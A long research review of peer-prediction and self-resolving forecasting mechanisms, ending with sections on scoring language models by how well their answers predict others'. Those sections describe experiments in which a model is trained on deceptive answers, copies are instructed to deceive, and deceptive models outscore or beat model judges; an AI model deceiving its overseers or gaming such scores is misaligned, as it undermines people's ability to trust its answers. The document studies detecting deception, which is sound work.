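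In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) studied trivia questions, which are closer to the Africa example. In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 questions, saw the answers, and estimated how many other people would know each answer. The students repeated this twice. As their own score rose from 43% to 88%, their average overestimate grew from 9 to 12 percentage points, and the correlation between their estimates and the questions' real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

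In a second experiment, though, seeing the answers helped students rank the questions by difficulty more accurately, perhaps because an obscure answer is a sign of a hard question. Their rankings got worse with repetition whether or not they saw the answers. In a third experiment, students read each question without having to answer it first, and their estimates did not get significantly worse with repetition. Tullis and Feder conclude that the main problem for people who have learned an answer is that they lack good clues to what others know, not that they rely too heavily on their own experience.

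Both studies suggest that experts have a rough idea of what less informed people think but overestimate how much those people know. *Remembering others’ knowledge*, a study of how learners judge a partner's expertise, adds that this bias is strongest for unfamiliar subjects. It also cites research showing that experts are particularly good at recognising other experts, which should help them forecast answers at the top level.

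The mechanisms specifically need experts to know which wrong answer people will give, and a more capable agent does not automatically know how a less capable one fails. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) used language models to simulate school students answering maths questions. It found correlations of up to 0.82 between the simulated and real difficulty of the questions, but the simulations did not reliably predict which wrong answers students chose. Most models that were weaker at maths simulated students better than stronger ones did. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found a similar problem in 21 models, which kept performing at close to their full ability when researchers told them to act like weaker students.

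A designer can also use people's expectations of others without assuming that they are accurate. Martinie and colleagues weight each person's probability by how far it is from the average she expects others to give. They assume that someone with private information expects others to disagree with her. On their 500 science statements, with 459 participants, a version that also pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1 scored 6.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than a simple average did. But the method would also give a large weight to a misinformed person who is certain that everybody else is wrong.

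### Ranking answers by who predicts whom

The first experiments based on this hierarchy dropped the payments and used only the assumption about who can predict whom. In *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2021) asked people an open question and then asked what they thought others would answer. Respondents did not have to state probabilities, and the designer did not need to know the possible answers in advance. Kong and colleagues note that nobody had tested the 2018 mechanisms on people, partly because these require either many tasks or forecasts of whole distributions.

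For every pair of answers a and g, the method counts how many people gave a and predicted g. It then finds the ranking of answers that maximises the sum of the squared counts over all pairs where a ranks above g. If people can predict only answers at their own level or below, the best answer should rank first.

Suppose 20 people say Maine and 16 of them predict that others will say Florida, while 80 people say Florida and only one of them predicts Maine. Putting Maine first gives a sum of 16² = 256, and putting Florida first gives 1, so Maine wins. If the question were a well-known trick and 24 of the 80 predicted Maine, Florida would win with 24² = 576. Like the surprisingly popular rule, the method works poorly when everybody has heard of the minority answer.

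Kong and colleagues compared their top-ranked answer with the most common answer on 152 questions.

| Subject | Questions | Respondents per questionnaire | Correct, top-ranked answer | Correct, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 28–247 | 29 | 24 |
| Positions in the board game Go | 30 | 28–76 | 28 | 23 |
| General knowledge | 44 | 28–298 | 41 | 35 |
| Pronunciation of Chinese characters | 43 | 35–105 | 36 | 34 |
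| Total | 152 | | 134 | 116 |

The ranking was right on 88% of the questions, while the most common answer was right on 76%, so using the ranking halved the errors from 36 to 18. The improvement was smallest for the Chinese characters.

One problem was to work out how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The most common answer was three, which 134 people gave. The right answer is four, because the small circle's centre travels around a circle with four times the small circle's radius. Only 16 people gave that answer, but the method ranked it first. Another question was which river forms the border between China and North Korea. Of 82 respondents, 74 named the Yalu and only three knew that the Tumen also forms part of the border. The method again picked the right answer.

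The results also show that experts cannot always predict the answers of everyone below them. In one problem, 85% of a city's taxis are green and the rest are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a taxi was blue. The chance that it was blue is 41%. People who gave this answer predicted the common mistake of 80%, but not the rarer mistakes of 12% and 20%. People who answered 80% did predict those rarer mistakes. Kong and colleagues had allowed for this in their model by assuming only that people cannot predict answers above their own level. The 2018 model is stricter, because an agent who reaches one level also observes every level below it.

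The experiments provide little evidence about incentives, because respondents received a flat payment for everything except the Go problems, where they earned more for correct answers. Kong and colleagues also chose several classic puzzles with well-known wrong answers. They compared their method only with the most common answer, so it is unclear whether the method would beat the surprisingly popular rule, which uses more detailed predictions.

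An unusual false belief can look like expertise under this method. Someone who holds such a belief usually knows what most people think, but most people have never heard of it, so the method may rank that person's answer first. To limit such cases, Kong and colleagues discarded any answer given by only one person or by no more than 3% of respondents. This rule can also discard correct answers that few people know. Three people, 3.7% of the respondents, knew about the Tumen. If only two had known, the method would have discarded the right answer.

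## Forecasting markets settled by a later, better-informed forecaster

Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanisms depend on what agents already know when they arrive. A designer can also create a better-informed peer by having agents answer in turn, each seeing all the earlier answers, so the last agent has the most information. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) build a forecasting market on this idea in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. An ordinary prediction market pays its traders once the outcome is known, but theirs is for yes-or-no questions whose answers may never be known, such as whether a policy saved lives.

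### How the market pays

1. The market opens with a forecast, such as 50%. Agents arrive one at a time, and each states her own probability once.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small probability α.
3. The last forecast, r, takes the place of the correct answer. An agent who moved the market's forecast from q₀ to q₁ receives r ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).
4. The last k agents receive a flat fee instead, because too few people came after them.

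The formula is the logarithmic scoring rule with the final forecast's probability in place of a definite yes or no. An agent gains if her forecast predicts the final one better than the previous forecast did, and loses if it does worse. The designer can also let agents trade contracts. A "yes" contract then pays 70 cents if the final forecast is 70%.

Because the market closes at random, no agent knows whether she will be among the last k. If the designer wants to score about 50 agents and sets k at 6, α is 1/56, and each agent has roughly a 90% chance that her payment will depend on her forecast.

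Suppose the question is whether a training programme helped people find work. The market opens at 50%, and each agent has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The first two agents both have evidence for "yes", so they use Bayes' rule to raise the forecast to 70% and then to 84.5%. A third agent sets the final forecast and, for simplicity, is the only one who receives the flat fee.

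| | Third agent's evidence says "yes" | Third agent's evidence says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Final forecast | 92.7% | 70% |
| First agent's payment | +0.275 | +0.082 |
| Second agent's payment | +0.126 | −0.066 |

The second agent can lose money by being honest, but she expects to gain 0.057 on average. If her evidence had been "no", she would have expected to gain 0.087 by honestly moving the forecast back to 50% and 0.030 by pretending it was "yes".

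### Why a later forecaster can stand in for the truth

After forecasting 84.5%, the second agent thinks there is a 63.8% chance that the third will forecast 92.7% and a 36.2% chance that the third will forecast 70%. The third agent's expected forecast is therefore 84.5%, the same as the second's. The two are always equal when an agent is honest and her successor believes her. If she expected a better-informed person to forecast higher on average, she would already have reason to raise her own forecast.

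The final agent has to see the earlier forecasts for this to work. Suppose the designer scored the first agent against someone who had not seen her forecast and had only one piece of evidence. The first agent would believe 70% but expect her peer to say 53% on average, so she would do best to report 53%.

But an agent can try to mislead a peer who sees her forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the first agent's evidence usually leads to a forecast of 49% and very occasionally to one of 99%. The second agent knows almost nothing. When the first agent has the usual evidence, she earns about zero if she reports 49%, but about 0.64 if she claims 99%, because the second agent follows her.

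Independent evidence reduces both temptations. In the last example, suppose the later agents' evidence is right 70% of the time. With eight later pieces of evidence, the liar still expects to gain about 0.06, but with nine she expects to lose about 0.05. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the gap between an agent's belief and the final forecast she expects is at most

¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)^k,

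where k is the number of later signals she can't see, η is the lowest probability of any signal, and δ measures how informative the weakest agent's signal is. For evidence that is right 70% of the time, the limit is 0.20 after ten signals and 0.006 after fifty.

### The equilibrium and its price

If k is large enough, it is a strict equilibrium for every agent to report honestly and to believe that the earlier agents did so too. The proof makes five assumptions:

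- Agents are rational and care only about expected payment, and they all know this about each other.
- They share a common prior and know that they do.
- Different signals lead an agent to different forecasts, so others can work out her signal from her forecast.
- Agents' signals are independent once the correct answer is given.
- Every agent's signal carries at least some minimum of information, and none is conclusive.

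The designer doesn't need to know who the experts are, but differences in expertise can require a much larger market. When all agents have signals that are right 70% of the time, the formula for a strict equilibrium gives k = 6. If accuracy ranges from 60% to 90%, it gives k ≈ 300. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer later agents may be enough in practice.

Agents can still agree to ignore the question, but this earns them little. If everyone repeats the opening forecast, they all score zero. If everyone says 99%, only the first agent makes a profit. This depends on scoring each agent against the closing forecast. If the designer instead scored each agent against the agent four places later, for example, agents could alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited amounts.

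Srinivasan and colleagues have not yet tested the market on people. They suggest that a designer with k trusted forecasters place them last, which is similar to having teaching assistants check essays.

### An expert says Maine and a novice has the last word

Suppose the market asks whether Maine is the US state closest to Africa. As in the truth serum example, the forecast for Maine starts at 12%, and 20% of people know the answer if it is Maine. This time, if the answer is another state, 0.2% of people are mistakenly sure it is Maine. The first forecaster therefore raises the forecast to 93% if they are an expert, or lowers it to 10% if they are a guesser.

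Now suppose a guesser follows the expert and sets the final forecast. Florida looks closest to the guesser, but she knows she is a hundred times more likely to see someone forecast 93% for Maine if Maine is the answer than if it isn't. She therefore lowers the forecast only slightly, to 92%, and the expert earns 1.66. Earlier mechanisms paid the expert according to what a guesser believed without the expert's help. This one lets the guesser learn from the expert first, so knowing how tempting Florida looks no longer gives the expert a reason to lie.

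The guesser needs no geography, but she has to interpret the expert's forecast as the expert intended.

| How the final forecaster treats the report of 93% | Final forecast for Maine | Expert's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the expert's prior and trusts her | 92% | +1.66 |
| Thinks 5% of people would be wrongly sure of Maine | 31% | −1.11 |
| Dismisses the report | 10% | −2.10 |

If the expert said 10% herself, she would earn close to zero in all three cases. So she does better by hiding her knowledge if she thinks the final forecaster is more than 44% likely to dismiss it. The guesser in the second row is rational and listens to the expert, but they disagree about how often confident people are wrong, and this is enough to make honesty unprofitable. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, considered such markets as a way to settle disputes about whether one claim is relevant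 to another, and concluded that they are truthful only with a common prior.

If guessers make up 80% of the crowd and all dismiss what they read, the market fails in the same way as output agreement. An expert who expects the other experts to say 93% should predict an average final forecast of about 27%. Once the other experts also say 27%, the average falls to 13%, and it keeps falling until everybody says 10%.

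Signals also aren't independent when agents share an impression. Suppose three guests judge a hotel by its lobby, which indicates quality correctly 80% of the time. If each treats the others' forecasts as independent evidence, the market moves from 50% to 80%, 94% and 98.5%, even though all three saw the same lobby. The last guest has seen more forecasts than the first but knows no more about the hotel. An expert who has found mould then has a reason to report 98.5% too if she expects later guests to keep judging by the lobby. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that signals may be independent only after accounting for effort and expertise as well as the correct answer, and leave this case to future work.

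### Will traders take the question at face value?

A simpler self-resolving market settles bets at its own closing price. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) explains why an informed trader might follow a misinformed crowd in one. In an ordinary market, the further the price is from the truth, the more she can earn by correcting it. In a self-resolving market, she profits from a correction only if the closing price also moves toward the truth, which may never happen.

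They nevertheless suggest that traders will bet on what they believe, because the question is the only thing all of them can be expected to notice. They call this the face-value hypothesis. It is less reassuring for the Africa question, because an expert who expects others to take the question at face value also expects most of them to bet on Florida.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams found that trading was very similar in the two kinds of market, but they had only six participants. In a later experiment, reported in *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) found that their average accuracy was practically equal. This supports the hypothesis for the questions tested, but average accuracy doesn't show what happens when a knowledgeable minority faces a confident majority.

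A designer could let a separate market of experts settle the main one, as Graefe and Weinhardt proposed in 2008. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams object that this requires knowing who the experts are, which is often what a market is supposed to reveal. *Evidence Markets* (2026) instead describes a market resolved by evidence that traders submit. An expert could then submit the distances to Maine and Florida, but the designer would have to stop traders from gaining by withholding unfavourable evidence.

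### Manipulators

Some traders may care more about the final forecast than about their payment. For example, a company might want the market to forecast that its product is safe. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reviews research on ordinary markets, in which manipulators' orders increased what informed traders could earn, and attempts to move real markets had only brief effects. But the paper's own study found that manipulation does more harm when traders can move the price that determines the payout.

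The blogger McCluskey (2024), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*, raises the same worry about markets that settle at their own price. Nobody is reliably rewarded for correcting a distorted price, so a manipulator may be able to set it at will. McCluskey considers the random close an important improvement. If M of N traders are manipulators, the chance that one of them trades last is M/N, or 10% if 10 of 100 traders are manipulators. The real risk may be higher, because honest traders who treat a manipulator's earlier forecast as evidence will include some of its distortion in their own forecasts.

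McCluskey also questions where the honest traders come from. Expecting them seems safer when there is even a small chance that the truth will settle the market. If traders know it never will, they have less reason to expect honesty from whoever comes last.

The market also works only if later traders learn something new. McCluskey's example is a market in spring 2020 on whether a social media site should suppress claims that COVID came from a laboratory. People have since gained better evidence, though not enough to settle the matter, so traders in 2020 could sensibly have tried to predict later opinion. Traders asked how many angels fit on the head of a pin would have no better-informed opinion to predict.

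### Predicting another team's median

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, choose the better-informed peers in advance. They divide forecasters with strong track records into separate teams and pay each person based on how close her forecast is to the other team's median.

Their first experiment used ten questions about the near future, on topics such as COVID cases, oil prices and the weather, so that they could check the answers. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. In two of them, the five best forecasters won $100 each, and in the control group the prizes went to five people drawn at random.

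| What the prizes depended on | Participants | Median error (lower is better) | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Forecasts of an expert panel | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Chance | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |

The errors are on a standardised scale where zero is the control group's mean. Predicting the panel was as good as predicting reality on this measure, and slightly worse on one that used each participant's full range of forecasts. The panel had 17 "superforecasters", people who had excelled in an earlier tournament, and their prizes depended on real outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that people work hard to predict experts who are trying to be right, but it didn't test what happens when two groups have only each other to predict.

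The second study came closer to that. In summer 2020, two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many COVID deaths 13 policies would prevent in the United States. The teams' rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. Both teams ranked a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order near the top, estimating that it would save more than 40,000 lives.

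But agreement between teams is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasters' median for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the real figure was almost 379,000. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that forecasters could also converge by finding the same leading study and repeating its results. In an anonymous survey afterward, seven of 19 forecasters said their reports had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

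Karger and colleagues use an example to show that forecasters may settle on an arbitrary answer. Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. Answering zero takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick search and 500 million takes serious modelling, but agreeing on any of the three is an equilibrium.

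One solution is to include someone who always does the research. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna will say 500 million after careful research, and that the same research would lead them to the same number, they can win only by matching her. But this relies on a prize that requires unanimity. When the payment depends on a team's median, one conscientious person among twelve cannot change the median if the other eleven say zero. The designer then needs most forecasters to be conscientious and to know this about each other.

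Private knowledge causes the same problem here as in the Africa question. A forecaster who has read an obscure article in a foreign language does best to ignore it if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5%. Sharing also works for the Africa question if one expert on each team can convince the rest that the answer is Maine. Without discussion, the median answer of a team with 20% experts is Florida, so an expert on the other team does best to predict Florida.

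Forecasters could also contact a friend on the other team and agree on a number. The designers try to prevent this with anonymity and additional teams. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) nevertheless proposes the method for long-range catastrophic risks, where forecasters can't wait for the outcome.

### Using outcomes to choose the peers

Peers' forecasts can make scores less dependent on luck even when outcomes are known. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses forecasting competitions, which usually score each person against what happened. Suppose an event with a 5% chance happens. A good forecaster who said 6% has a squared error of 0.88, while someone who said 50% has an error of only 0.25. Over a few dozen questions, such luck can let a weaker forecaster win. Competitors who want to win may also exaggerate, because a lucky extreme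 forecast helps them more than a good average score.

WOMAC, short for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd", uses the outcomes, once they are known, to identify the most accurate forecasters. Each person is then scored against the average forecast of her most accurate peers. If that average is 4%, the errors in the example become 0.0004 and 0.21, and the better forecaster gets the better score. Unlike surrogate scoring rules, which correct for a peer's errors, WOMAC is designed to select peers who make few errors.

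The researchers tested WOMAC on 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions from a 2023 contest, and on 304 forecasters and 58 questions from a US government tournament. They repeatedly scored people on some of the questions and checked how well the scores predicted their accuracy on ten others. In both datasets, WOMAC scores predicted accuracy better than ordinary scores did. Averaging the forecasts of roughly the top 5% of forecasters worked best, though the exact share mattered little.

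In a competition that included the Africa question among many others, a confident majority for Florida would not hurt an expert's score if the most accurate 5% of forecasters knew the answer was Maine. But an expert who knows more than the top 5% can still get a worse score than she deserves. If their average for Maine is 30% and she correctly says 90%, her squared error is 0.36, compared with 0.01 if the designer had scored her against the outcome.

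The researchers prove that honesty is an equilibrium when a competition scores people against the true probabilities, under certain assumptions about how forecasts are distributed. They have no such proof for WOMAC, which they describe as too complex to analyse directly. Past data also cannot show whether people would have forecast differently under WOMAC. Because it needs enough questions with known outcomes to identify the accurate forecasters, WOMAC cannot replace the self-resolving market when no outcomes become known.

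## Language models scored by how well their answers predict others'

In the self-resolving market, later forecasters read the earlier forecasts before making their own. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) uses a similar idea in a mechanism that needs only three agents. Other researchers have since adapted it to score language models.

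### Three agents who need not be alike

Alice, Bob and Chloe watch a political debate, and somebody wants to know who each of them thinks won. They care about different things, so their opinions may differ systematically. The mechanism works as follows:

1. Alice forecasts Bob's answer.
2. Chloe gives her own answer, and Alice sees it.
3. Alice forecasts Bob's answer again.
4. The mechanism scores both forecasts against Bob's answer with the logarithmic rule.

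Alice is the predictor, Bob is the target and Chloe is the source. Alice receives the sum of her two forecasts' scores. Chloe receives the score of the second forecast minus three times the score of the first. She cannot affect the first forecast, so she does best by making the second as accurate as possible, which means answering honestly. The mechanism swaps Bob's and Chloe's roles at random, which gives Bob the same incentive.

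The factor of three makes the payments add up to twice the improvement in Alice's forecast. On average, this improvement is the mutual information between Chloe's and Bob's answers, given what Alice already knows. Distorting the answers cannot increase it, so the group earns the most by being honest. The only other way to earn as much is to relabel their answers consistently, for example by all swapping the two candidates' names.

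The agents can be very different because Alice forecasts one particular person's answer from another's. In the hotel example, an unobservant guest lied because the mechanism turned her report of a high experience into a forecast of 0.46, but she expected 0.28. If Alice knows how unobservant this guest is, she forecasts 0.28 after a high report and 0.23 after a low one. These are the guest's own beliefs, so the guest has no reason to lie. Alice would learn as much from somebody who always disagrees with Bob as from somebody who always agrees with him.

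Alice can also take account of what is being judged. Schoenebeck and Yu describe a reviewer who likes a paper but thinks its topic is unpopular. A mechanism that learns from ratings of many papers may misjudge what others will say about this one, but Alice has read the paper and can consider its topic when predicting their answers.

This relies on a common prior, because Alice must interpret Chloe's answer as Chloe expects. It also requires a version of stochastic relevance. For any two answers Chloe might give, there must be some observation Alice could have made that would lead her to forecast Bob's answer differently depending on which of the two Chloe gave.

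In a second version, Bob earns the amount by which Alice's forecast of his own answer improves, measured by the logarithmic score. The Bayesian truth serum is a special case in which the rest of the crowd takes Chloe's place. This version depends on the logarithmic rule. In one example with the quadratic rule, Bob earns 0.088 by being honest and 0.099 by lying. Schoenebeck and Yu suggest replacing Alice with a learning algorithm, so people would only have to answer the question.

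### Scoring a model's answer

Qiu, Carroll and Allen put a language model in Alice's place in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Several models answer a question, and each takes a turn as the source while the others are targets. For a source's answer Aₛ and a target's answer Aₜ, the source scores

log Pr(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pr(Aₜ),

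where the probabilities come from a separate model, the predictor. The source's final score combines these amounts across all targets and, if there are several, all predictors.

The answers include the model's reasoning and usually run to several hundred words. A language model gives a probability to each piece of text given the text before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer. The researchers show the predictor three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, then a new question with only the source's answer. They compute the probability the predictor gives to the target's actual answer, repeat this without the source's answers, and subtract the second result from the first.

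Like Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanisms, the design in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* assumes that better-informed agents can predict less informed ones. The paper's slides first describe a scheme that asks each agent to predict the other's answer and rewards agents who predict well and are hard to predict. An agent could exploit this scheme by predicting honestly but answering at random. The paper's design therefore collects only answers from the agents and has a separate model make the predictions.

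### What the theorems promise

If all agents and predictors share a prior, everyone being honest is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average score. But the proof shows only that honesty scores at least as well as lying. For example, if everybody knows that 20% of people say Maine, and expertise is independent, a source's answer doesn't help the predictor predict the target's, so Maine and Florida both score zero.

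A second theorem drops the shared prior. It assumes that the beliefs of the *n* agents and *m* predictors are independent draws from the same population. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε per comparison by lying, provided that

m, n ≥ [16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ].

Here |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ is the most that one agent's answer can change the log probability of another's, and L₀ is the largest difference between the log probabilities that two members of the population give to the same answer.

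Suppose I₀ + L₀ = 2, there are four possible answers, and δ is 5%. To bring ε down to 0.01, the designer needs about 18,000 agents and as many predictors. The term derived in the appendix has ε² in place of ε, which would raise the number to about three million. Free text has many more possible answers, so it needs an even larger pool. The theorem gives a sufficient size, so smaller pools may work, but it offers little support for the training experiment below, which used four agents and one predictor.

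### Maine and Florida under this score

In the version of the Africa question where either 10% or 30% of people know the answer, with equal probability, the predictor starts with a probability of 0.20 that the target will say Maine. It raises this to 0.25 if the source says Maine and lowers it to 0.1875 if the source says Florida. The source's scores, in natural logarithms, are as follows.

| Source's answer | Target says Maine | Target says Florida |
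|---|---|---|
| Maine | +0.223 | −0.065 |
| Florida | −0.065 | +0.016 |

The source's expected score depends on what she believes about the target.

| Source | Her probability that the target says Maine | Expected score for Maine | Expected score for Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who shares the predictor's prior | 0.25 | +0.0074 | −0.0045 |
| Guesser | 0.1875 | −0.0106 | +0.0005 |
| Expert who knows how tempting Florida is | 0.10 | −0.0358 | +0.0075 |

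With a shared prior, the expert and the guesser both do best by answering honestly. But an expert who understands the crowd's mistake does better by saying Florida, as she did under the mechanism of Miller and colleagues. The source cannot affect log Pr(Aₜ), so subtracting it doesn't change her incentives. Without that term, the score is the same as Miller and colleagues' mechanism with the logarithmic rule, so she switches answers at the same belief, about 0.218. Adding more predictors does not help if they all make the same forecasts.

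The subtraction reduces the reward for following a convention. If everyone says Florida and the predictor has learned to expect this, they all score zero. But if the predictor keeps its old forecasts, they each score 0.016 by all saying Florida and 0.223 by all saying Maine, compared with an average of 0.002 for honesty. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that the predictor's forecasts match the agents' actual behavior. In the experiments, the researchers did not train the predictor, although it could pick up a simple habit from the three earlier answers.

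In a written answer, the expert can also say that the answer is Maine but most people say Florida. If this leads the predictor to lower its forecast for Maine to 0.10, she expects to score 0.037, about five times as much as she would by just saying Florida. The text then serves the same purpose as the extra questions in the truth serum. But she gets this score for describing other people's answers, and would score just as much if she left out her own.

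### Retraining a model that had learned to lie

The main experiment in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. The researchers first trained the model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using the correct answers.

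Four copies of the original model answered each question, one of them instructed to deceive. The predictor was SmolLM-135M, about one sixtieth their size. The researchers trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer, to prefer the higher-scoring one. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on the ratings of a model judge, which grades each answer from 1 to 10, even when the judge had seven billion parameters.

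The damaged model probably retained many of the right answers, and three of the four copies were answering honestly. The experiment therefore shows that the score can favour honest answers over deliberate lies when most agents are honest, but not that it can correct a mistake the honest copies also make. Models that had not learned to deceive changed little under the same training.

The researchers also scored ordinary Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and larger models generally scored higher. Across subjects, the average score correlated with average accuracy at 0.50. The correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge, which includes the Africa question, it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy.

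### Does a weaker predictor work better?

Qiu and colleagues report that the score detects deception better as the agents get larger relative to the predictor. In these tests, honest and deceptive agents were copies of the same model with different instructions. The agents had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the predictors had between 0.135 and 7 billion. Language models acting as judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the agents were more than 100 times larger than the predictor.

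They explain this by comparing the predictor to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out much of the case alone, but a weak one has to rely on the informant, so the weak juror is helped more by an honest informant and misled more by a dishonest one.

The detailed results are less orderly. When the agents were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 79% of questions with a predictor of 0.36 billion parameters, 80% with 0.5 billion and 77% with 1.5 billion. With 3 billion, the figure fell to 44%, worse than chance. But it was 74% when the predictor was Qwen2.5-7B itself, the same size as the agents.

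Another test measured the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness. The agents were four models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1 billion | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3 billion | −0.042 | 0.185 |
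| 7 billion | −0.160 | 0.238 |

All the correlations are low, partly because an answer can only be right or wrong while scores vary continuously. The small predictors clearly beat judges of the same size, but the best result came from the largest judge. The juror comparison doesn't explain why the largest predictor gave lower scores to correct answers than to incorrect ones. A juror who needs no informant should find honest and dishonest informants about equally useless, which would give a correlation near zero.

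The results support using a small predictor when no judge is strong enough to be trusted, but they don't support a general rule that weaker predictors are better. The researchers recommend trying several predictors on questions with known answers. Peer prediction takes more computing time than a model judge, about 20 to 80 hours on a single processor for the whole set of questions, compared with 10 to 30 hours.

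### Do the tests include shared mistakes?

The slides introduce the method with the same rolling-circle puzzle that Kong and colleagues used, but the experiments include no separate test on questions with a popular wrong answer. Most of the deceptive agents had instructions to write false but convincing answers, and agents that invent falsehoods may invent different ones.

The closest tests had a majority of deceptive agents. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two of the four agents were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two agents were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Even then, an agent generally scored higher by being honest than it would have by switching to deception while the others stayed the same.

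Qiu and colleagues also checked whether the score just measures similarity to the majority. They used agents from different model families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, and small predictors still did well. They got similar results with a model that had learned to mislead people as a side effect of training on human approval. These are good controls for deliberate deception, but they don't cover sincere mistakes that most models share.

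A weak predictor could make that problem worse. Suppose it has no information about the Africa question and gives Maine and Florida equal chances. After seeing either answer, it gives an 80% chance that the next agent will say the same. If 20% of agents say Maine, a source's expected score is −0.64 for Maine and +0.19 for Florida. The predictor relies heavily on the source, as in the juror comparison, but here that rewards the popular mistake, Florida. From earlier answers to other questions, the predictor could learn how often two agents agree, but not that the popular answer to this question is wrong.

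### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another, answered by 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

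In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. So on about one question in seven, at least one model was right and the majority vote was wrong. An agent that answers such a question correctly may be in the same position as the expert who says Maine.

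When no model is expert enough to answer a question correctly, no method that chooses among the models' answers can be right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that they all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. An estimate of this share based on correlations between pairs of models was 2.1%. The models all failed on 12.7% of a set of graduate-level science questions in free-response form.

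Adding more models to a panel brings in little new information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that *k* correlated votes are worth,

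k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With φ = 0.391, nine votes are worth 2.2, and even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6. Methods that weight the models by their estimated accuracy recovered at most 11% of what the panel lost through its shared errors.

The theorem for differing priors requires thousands of agents and predictors whose beliefs are drawn independently from a population. Correlated errors among current models make it doubtful that a long list of them would meet this requirement, although such errors are not direct evidence about the models' beliefs about each other.

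Choosing models from different families helps less than it might seem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each model accepts a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this only to 8.2%, and independent models would still do it 4% of the time.

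The researchers tested 15 models with up to 405 billion parameters, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation also fell, but shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

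Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the truth. The designer asks the models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But two models that wrongly say Florida is closer to Africa than Maine is, and deny the reverse, would pass this test.

### Asking whether two answers share a source

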